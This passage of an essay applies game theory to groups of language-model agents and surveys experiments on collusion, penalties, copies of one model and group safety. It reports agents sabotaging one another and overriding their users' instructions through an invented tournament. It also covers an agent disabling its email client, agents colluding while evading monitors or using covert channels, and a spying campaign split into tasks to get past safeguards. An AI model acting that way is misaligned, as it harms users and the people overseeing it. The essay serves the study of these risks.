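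Informal reports may work better. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested language agents gossip publicly in a repeated game where one player can give up some of its own reward to help another. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), such gossip can sustain cooperation when each agent reads the others' messages before it acts. A market that relied on gossip would need a defence against agents that lie about their rivals.

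### Programs that read each other

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed how players could cooperate in a single round without fines, payments or the prospect of future rounds. Each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Suppose both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect." Both then earn 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

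This program is fragile, because renaming a single variable would make two otherwise identical programs defect. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a more flexible program, FairBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. The paper proposes using language models to interpret the opponent's code instead of searching for a proof.

Language models may already read code well enough to predict whether a program will cooperate. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate in all ten rounds against a cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers scrambled the names in the code.

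Suppose two programs each cooperate if they classify the other as a reciprocator, and each classification is independently correct 88 per cent of the time. Each program then earns 2.87 on average, while a program that always defects earns 1.48 against them. A defecting program designed to look cooperative would earn more than a reciprocator only if it were misclassified more than 47 per cent of the time.

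Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had Kimi K2, an open model, write programs for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and revise them after seeing the opponent's code. Some agents were told to deceive when useful, but they did not substantially outperform their opponents. In simulated selection, however, a population of deceptive agents was as stable as one of cooperative agents. The programs came to rely on simple reciprocity rather than on reading code, so the experiment is only weak evidence that readable code produces cooperation.

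Nobody can yet read a language model's weights the way people read a short program. So to use this method, a language agent would have to let a short program make its decision, and convince its partner that the program really does so.

### Published penalties in a market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested escalating penalties on language agents that ran two competing firms. Each firm chose how much of each of two products to make, and prices fell as output rose. The firms could collude by dividing the market, each leaving one product mostly to the other.

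A monitoring program checked the public record of each round for this pattern. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of the round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms could also earn back their good standing. Every round, both firms received a notice of what the program was monitoring and their current standing.

The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, with 90 runs under each condition. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without rules, 44 per cent when the prompt only prohibited collusion, and 5.6 per cent with the penalties. Two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more when the prompt prohibited it.

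Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give the condition for deterrence as pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the probability of a penalty, S is its expected cost and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion in one round. This is the same condition as in the fine example. If collusion raises profit by 20 per cent, the extra is a sixth of the collusive profit, so a 35 per cent fine deters it only if the firm pays in about half the rounds. The gain and the penalty must also be measured over the same period. In runs with any sanctions, the first took effect around round five, and colluding firms could have collected the extra profit several times by then.

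The penalties clearly changed the agents' behaviour, but did not deter collusion from the start. The program issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs included at least one sanction. Fines should have been rare if the agents had understood from the beginning that collusion would be unprofitable. The researchers also measured collusion with the same two indicators that the program monitored, market concentration and specialisation, so firms that learned to collude in some other way could have looked competitive.

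### Charging for harm by degree

Any fixed threshold gives agents a reason to stay just below it. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, April 2026) proposes giving each interaction a probability of being beneficial instead of labelling it safe or unsafe.

In the basic set-up, an interaction is beneficial with probability p and harmful otherwise. A beneficial interaction is worth 2 to the two agents. In a harmful one, they lose 1 and do 2 units of harm to others. The agents' expected gain is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so they profit whenever p is above one third. Subtracting the expected harm to others, 2(1 − p), gives a total of 5p − 3, which is positive only if p is above 0.6. If the agents have to pay for the expected harm, their interests match everyone's, and there is no threshold to stay below.

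The simulations could not test whether this charge changes agents' behaviour, because the agents followed fixed scripts. Raising it from zero to its highest setting therefore left the average probability of harm at 0.315, while total welfare fell from 262 to −68. The highest setting counted the harm twice, because it charged each of the two agents for the full amount. At half that setting, which counted the harm once, welfare was 97.

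Aiersilan and Savitt also report that strict rules cut welfare by 40 per cent without reducing the probability of harm. But the strict simulation had different payoffs and two more agents than the baseline, one of them adversarial, so tests that varied one rule at a time are more informative. Raising the audit rate from 0 to 50 per cent made almost no difference to harm, as expected with scripted agents. Lowering the harm score at which agents were frozen from 0.65 to 0.35 reduced harm by 8 per cent and welfare by 26 per cent. A freeze can work on a scripted agent because it removes the agent from the market. A threshold of 0.20 made both harm and welfare worse.

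In a companion simulation, an adaptive standard for accepting interactions reduced harm by 34 per cent and raised welfare when the full charge applied. Graded scores also detected an agent that cut its costs by 98 per cent and lowered the quality of its work while still passing every pass-or-fail test. But the scores need calibrating against human judgements. The formula never gives a probability below 12 or above 88 per cent, so even the most blatant fraud would be given a 12 per cent chance of being beneficial.

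### Whole economies of agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose using such rules across whole markets. They describe a "sandbox economy" in which agents trade with one another and connections to the human economy are controlled. This partial separation, perhaps with a separate currency, could keep a crash among fast-moving agents from spreading to the human economy. They also suggest giving every user's agent the same budget to bid for shared resources such as computing time, so that, ideally, no user would prefer what another user's agent had bought. But they acknowledge that more capable agents may still bid better, and that people without agents would need some other form of representation.

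A later proposal, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), combines market rules with minimum standards for each agent, continuous monitoring and outside regulation. Every agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner. Before a high-stakes task, it would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. Agents would also pay for harm to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with redundant text would pay a higher fee than one that added something new.

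Fines and bad reputations do little to deter an agent that can disappear and return under another name. The bond and the identity address this weakness. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if the overseer caught a quarter of defections, a bond of more than 8 would deter defection even if the agent owned nothing else.

The main argument for this approach is that people can observe and regulate transactions more easily than they can align an opaque model. Neither proposal has been tested as a whole, and the evidence for their parts comes from small simulations like those above.

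### What the designer has to know

All these rules depend on detecting violations reliably, but the designer does not have to prove what an agent intended. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues look for hidden agreements by monitoring outcomes, such as who produces what, instead of messages. This can catch agents that collude without communicating, but it misses harm that does not appear in the monitored data, including harm from some of the agreements that agents invent themselves.

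The designer also has to know roughly how much the agents could gain by defecting. A fine of 9 is enough in the example, where defecting gains at most 2, but if the true gain were 3, the fine would have to exceed 12. Fines that take a share of profit adjust to the stakes, and designers can revise the rules as they learn from the logs. Neither remedy helps with an agent that doesn't respond to incentives. In some of Tewolde and colleagues' games, GPT-4o recognised that one action was always best and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

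Proponents disagree about how to stop agents from gaming the rules. *Institutional AI* publishes the rules in full so that agents can respond to the penalties, and recommends testing the rules for loopholes. *Distributional AGI Safety* would hide monitoring details from agents. A market could compromise by publishing its penalties and audit rate but not which transactions it will audit, much as only tonight's choice has to stay secret in the two-route game.

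Safety rules can also put careful agents at a disadvantage, since safety checks take time and computing power. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that let safer agents charge more, though they admit that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance. They also describe a "leakage problem", which arises because a market is useful only if its agents can affect the outside world, and each connection to that world could allow harm. Human approval of important actions would help, but agents could overwhelm the reviewers with requests or manipulate them.

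The rules that help agents cooperate can also help them collude, as Tewolde and colleagues warn. A contract that requires either seller to pay the other for undercutting would stabilise high prices, just as the payment of 3 stabilises cooperation. The operators of a market that enforces contracts between agents therefore have to reject some contracts, which requires considering the effects on people who did not sign them.

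## What do open-ended agents do that the game leaves out?

A game model fixes the players, moves, payoffs and information in advance, but recent experiments show language agents departing from all four. Agents that can run code and write to shared systems can make arrangements that no rule covers. A market operator can reject a harmful contract only if the agents submit it for approval.

### Moves that nobody listed

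In the experiment with conflicting instructions mentioned earlier, which Anthropic described in August 2026, three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

The agents found many more moves than the three an analyst might have given them, which were to install their own version, give way or ask a human. Every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent locked the others out by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed on a truce, or the conflict remained unsettled. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while 98 per cent of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

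The 98 per cent describes only how the runs ended. In some of them, one agent first won by force and later reversed what it had done. The truces were also between copies of one model, and such copies may find it easier to agree than agents from different developers.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents invented a tournament in which they would compare how well the program performed in each language, and the winner would keep the codebase. In one case, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents honoured the result, abandoning their users' instructions.

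Game theory can explain why agents would propose a tournament. Suppose that an agent's payoff is 1 if its own version is installed and 0 otherwise, and that fighting lowers each agent's payoff by c. Three equally matched agents who fight to the end can each expect 1/3 − c, while a fair tournament gives each of them an expected 1/3. But nothing enforced the result, and a loser who went back to fighting could again expect 1/3 − c. Conceding is better only if c is at least 1/3, and in that case the fight was never worth starting. The losers' behaviour therefore doesn't fit payoffs that reflect only the users' instructions. The agents may have given some weight to keeping an agreement or avoiding further damage.

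The tournament stopped the conflict, but no user had agreed to the tournament. In many of the other truces, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflicting instructions and asked a human to decide. An analyst who checked only whether the conflict stopped would rate both outcomes equally.

A list of an agent's tools does not determine its moves either. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026), twenty researchers tried to break a small group of agents that had email, chat and control of their own machines. One researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually disabled its entire email client, without making sure that the secret was gone.

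Analysts can add each new move to the game and solve it again, as policy-space response oracles do. This covers what agents have already done, but a newer model may do something else. It also takes many runs. The small negotiation table earlier needed 11,844, which would take more than five years at four hours each if run one after another. A new model might replace the one the table describes before the table is finished.

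Limiting what agents can do works better than trying to predict what they will do. An agent without administrator rights cannot lock out other users, whatever plan it comes up with. The analyst can then assume the agent will do the worst its permissions allow, without listing every possible move. However, limiting permissions cannot prevent harm that an agent can do with the permissions its job requires. For example, an agent that has to replace a program must be able to overwrite it, so it can also overwrite parts that another agent has just written.

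### Copies that change together

In an early version of another experiment, Anthropic had 30 agents running the same model start work on a computer game at the same moment. Eighteen of them named their branch (a separate line of work in a shared code repository) "mvp-game-loop", although almost any name would have worked. The probability that two agents picked at random from the 30 chose the same name is therefore at least (18 × 17)/(30 × 29), or 35 per cent. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude.

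Nash equilibrium assumes that a player can change strategy while the others keep theirs. Copies of the same agent may never do so, because whatever leads one copy to change is likely to lead the others to change too. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, two copies that always make the same choice can't reach an outcome in which only one defects. They either both cooperate and earn 3 each, or both defect and earn 1 each.

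The usual model for players whose actions are linked is a correlated equilibrium. The players respond to a shared signal, as drivers do to a traffic light, and no player gains by ignoring it. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 overview, explains that this drops Nash's assumption that the players' policies are independent. But each player still considers changing its own action while the others keep theirs. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that the only correlated equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect, so this concept does not describe copies either.

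*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similarity equilibrium. A player who considers a new strategy assumes that the other player will also adopt it with probability b, and will otherwise keep their current strategy. This is a Nash equilibrium if b is 0, while if b is 1 the players must use whichever strategy is best when everyone uses it.

We can apply this to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players cooperate with probability p, and one considers cooperating slightly more often. This costs the player 1 + p for each unit of increase, and the expected change in the other player's behaviour is worth b(4 − p). The net gain is

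b(4 − p) − (1 + p).

This is the formula for reciprocity in the repeated game, with b in place of δ(c − d). Mutual defection is stable if b is at most 1/4, and mutual cooperation is stable if b is at least 2/3. Between those values, each player cooperates with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b), which is 2/3 when b is 1/2.

Larger groups need much greater similarity for the same guarantee. Kundu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium payoff is at most R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) below the best payoff that identical strategies could achieve, where b measures the players' similarity, n is the number of players, and R is the difference between a player's highest and lowest payoffs. With b = 0.95, this bound is 5 per cent of R for two players and 37 per cent for ten.

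They also gave nine models a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similar their opponent was to them. Six models always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, becoming fully cooperative between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of cases when the score was 80, but stopped cooperating as the score rose further. The theory therefore describes some models well and others badly. Claude and Gemini 3 Flash also responded to scores that were random noise, so a dishonest opponent might win their cooperation by inventing a score.

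Similarity between agents helps when they need to choose the same action but hurts when they need to choose different ones. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play single-round games without communication and told each one that the other player was running the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of two-player game. But when players had to choose different actions, several smaller models scored below −0.5, worse than if they had chosen at random. In games between teams with three actions to choose from, most models scored below 0 in nearly every type of game, though the two strongest models were not tested in these games.

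Copies can also fail because they reason correctly from the same information. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each does best by going straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst result. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models play against themselves and told them about a contract or an exchange of messages meant to prevent a crash. Crashes rose from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with contracts and to 26 per cent with messages. A model that expects the other driver to swerve does best by going straight, and both copies often concluded that they should do so.

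When designers know in advance where the agents must differ, they can avoid some of these failures by giving copies different roles or adding a number to each agent's branch name. Similarity equilibrium covers more cases, but someone has to estimate b, and two copies that behave alike in one task may behave differently in another.

Shared mistakes are harder to remove. If three independent checkers each miss 5 per cent of frauds, all three will miss the same fraud one time in 8,000, but three copies that always make the same mistakes will miss one fraud in 20. Anderson therefore recommends monitors from a different model family. This should help, but Kundu and colleagues cite evidence that models from different companies make similar errors and are vulnerable to similar attacks, so a mixed team will probably miss somewhere between one fraud in 8,000 and one in 20.

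### Payoffs that change with the task

The payoffs may change even if the analyst lists the right players and moves. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) argued that larger language models have coherent preferences, which survive changes such as translation or reordering the options. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preferences also survive a change of task. Five models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving money, saving animals or preventing a death. They made these choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task specified.

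The models' overall rankings of 50 outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. But about 61 per cent of the outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times higher in one task than in another. Some of the larger shifts may mean little, because these rates become unstable when a model is nearly indifferent to one of the outcomes. But the rate between money and human life also changed by a factor of about 1.9.

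In a separate test, Llama 3.3 70B compared countries on qualities such as beauty and democracy. Switching to a new task changed its choices significantly in 37 per cent of the comparisons between tasks, while paraphrasing the question did so in 10 per cent of tests. A developer who checks only paraphrases could therefore overestimate how stable a model's preferences are.

Suppose a market operator relies on the earlier fine, which had to exceed 8 to deter defection when an inspector caught a quarter of cases. If the agent came to value the gain from defecting 2.47 times as much relative to the fine, the fine would have to be almost 20. The operator can set a higher fine to allow for this, but only if it knows how far the exchange rate can move.

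Some preferences are more stable. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models to choose between films and found that they gave the same answer at least 96 per cent of the time when asked again. In the four larger models, rankings from similar questions correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found large differences among 30 models in how they chose between sooner and later rewards. When the scenario changed, some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while others barely changed. An analyst therefore has to test the specific model on the specific kind of choice.

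Agents can play a game differently even when its payoffs are only written in different units. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier experiment with rescaled payoffs to newer models and ten scales, from one hundredth of the original payoffs to a thousand times as much. The models played 10,000 prisoner's dilemmas of ten rounds each. The table gives each model's lowest and highest average cooperation rates across the ten scales.

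| Model | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37 | 45 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40 | 49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44 | 68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27 | 91 |

At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. Qwen and Grok did this across the larger scales too. The game was set in a criminal interrogation, so some models may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the police, but that would not explain why the effect reversed for Claude and Gemini at larger scales. The Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but told the models to maximise a reward. This fault cannot explain the whole result, because four of the five models were most sensitive to scale in English.

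Cobben and colleagues changed the description more drastically. Their benchmark contains 1,535 stories about AI risks, each structured as a simple two-player game. In the stories based on the prisoner's dilemma, both copies of a model cooperated 47 per cent of the time. When the models saw only the payoffs, they chose defection, the equilibrium action, 91 per cent of the time. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories based on the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken raised equilibrium play by 7.7 percentage points and made the best joint outcome 10.6 points less common.

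The models may still have been consistent, because a story about autonomous weapons mentions dangers to people outside the game, and a model that takes those dangers into account is playing for different payoffs from those in the table. The result still means that tests with bare numbers can be a poor guide to behaviour in a realistic setting. Tests with stories can also mislead, since an agent that seems cooperative in a story may defect when its job is to compare prices in a spreadsheet.

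Irrelevant details also affected how models played. When models only had to choose the same option as each other, they succeeded 85 per cent of the time. Putting the options in random order lowered this by 10.5 percentage points, because the models had partly been relying on which option came first. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found that describing the same prisoner's dilemma in terms of morality or risk changed both cooperation and payoffs.

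Not every model is this sensitive. When *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a public goods game as a community project, Llama 3.3 70B still contributed about 94 per cent of what it had, while the share of free riders among o1-mini agents fell from 69 to 46 per cent.

A richer model of preferences can capture some of this variation. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that several rankings predict a model's choices better than a single one. A game can include these rankings as private types of each agent, like the honest or hostile type of the invoice sender, with probabilities that depend on the task. The analyst still has to estimate those probabilities in the setting where the agent will work, and again whenever the prompt or the model changes. A new task may also bring out a ranking that did not appear in any test.

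Worst-case analysis avoids this problem on the attacker's side, because its guarantee holds whatever the attacker wants. But it holds only if the defender follows the calculated strategy. If the defender is itself a language agent whose choices change with the wording, it may not follow that strategy, and the guarantee may not apply to it.

### Channels that nobody provided

A game model also has to state who can communicate with whom. The OpenAI agents discussed earlier coordinated through a channel nobody had provided, although some declined to join (Simon, 2026, *The Crowd in the Machine*).

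Agents can communicate through anything that one of them can change and another can read, so taking away their messaging tool does not stop them from communicating. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment, for example, used their public listings. A cautious analyst can assume that all agents with access to a shared system can communicate, and treat them as a single player with all their permissions combined. If that player cannot cause a certain harm, the analyst can rule it out without knowing which channels exist.

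But the combined player may be very powerful. In the team designs described earlier, one agent drafted an action and another had to approve it. That protects against one compromised agent, but if all the agents involved coordinate, they can approve any action. To keep the guarantee, a designer has to leave final approval to something outside the group, or limit what the whole group can do.

### Safe agents in unsafe groups

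Suppose one agent can read customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, while another can send outside mail but cannot read the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but they can do it together if the first can leave a note that the second reads.

Anderson argues more generally that safety often doesn't carry over from agents to groups. A group can lack a property that all its members have, as with the advertising agents that would each defer to a person when alone but not when together. It can also have a dangerous ability that none of its members has. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had divided a spying campaign into tasks that looked harmless and given them to separate Claude agents. Safeguards that examined each task by itself did not catch the campaign.

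In that case, somebody designed the group to evade safeguards. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in ordinary teamwork. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents running the same model, Claude Opus 4.1. In ten tasks, the agents acted as business consultants in situations based on real cases of alleged corporate misconduct. In the other two, they wrote software to recommend news or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

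The organisations achieved more of the business goals than single agents but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. On a scale from 1 to 7, the consultants' proposals scored 2.92 points lower for ethics than single agents' proposals. Single agents refused more often, which raised their scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from which group also scored the organisations' proposals lower, at 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

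The records suggest two reasons. Agents with a narrow task, such as financial projections, often ignored ethical problems that a single agent considered because it could see the whole job. And when one agent objected or refused, the others sometimes stopped emailing it and continued without it. Reviewers were also an unreliable safeguard. In the news task, an agent whose own algorithm was more balanced still approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

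The failure came from how the organisation divided the work and the information. These agents had a shared goal, so their payoffs did not conflict as they do in the prisoner's dilemma. Shen and colleagues varied the size, roles and lines of communication in 90 organisations and found that these changes made little difference.

A newer model made more difference. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.48 to 0.05 for the consultants and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the hospital task. In the news task it stayed at 0.14, because single agents and organisations improved by the same amount. Shen and colleagues also found no consistent gap with two GPT models. Better training of individual agents can therefore make groups safer, but developers cannot assume that it will.

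In *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in a less controlled setting, Shapira and colleagues observed unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another and agents obeying people who had no authority over them. The researchers wanted to show that such failures can happen and did not try to measure how often they do. They also gave the agents unusually broad access and did not follow the software's security advice, so a more careful deployment might have fewer problems.

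Developers can test the whole group instead of only its members. This would have revealed the gap that Shen and colleagues found, but the result applies only to the group tested. Twenty different agents can form 15,504 teams of five, before counting different roles or instructions. If agents hire one another in an open market, nobody may know which team to test until it has formed.

Some guarantees can cover a group of agents even if not every team has been tested. The safety-filter theorem holds no matter what proposes the actions, so it also applies to several agents if one filter checks all their actions against the state they share. Separate filters are not enough. In the earlier budget example, a filter could safely approve a purchase of up to $55 from a balance of $100. If two agents share the account and each has its own filter, both filters might approve $55 at the same moment and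 overdraw the account by $10. A single filter handling requests one at a time would block the second purchase. This works because the harm is a number the filter can read from the account, but no such number shows whether a consultant's proposal is discriminatory.
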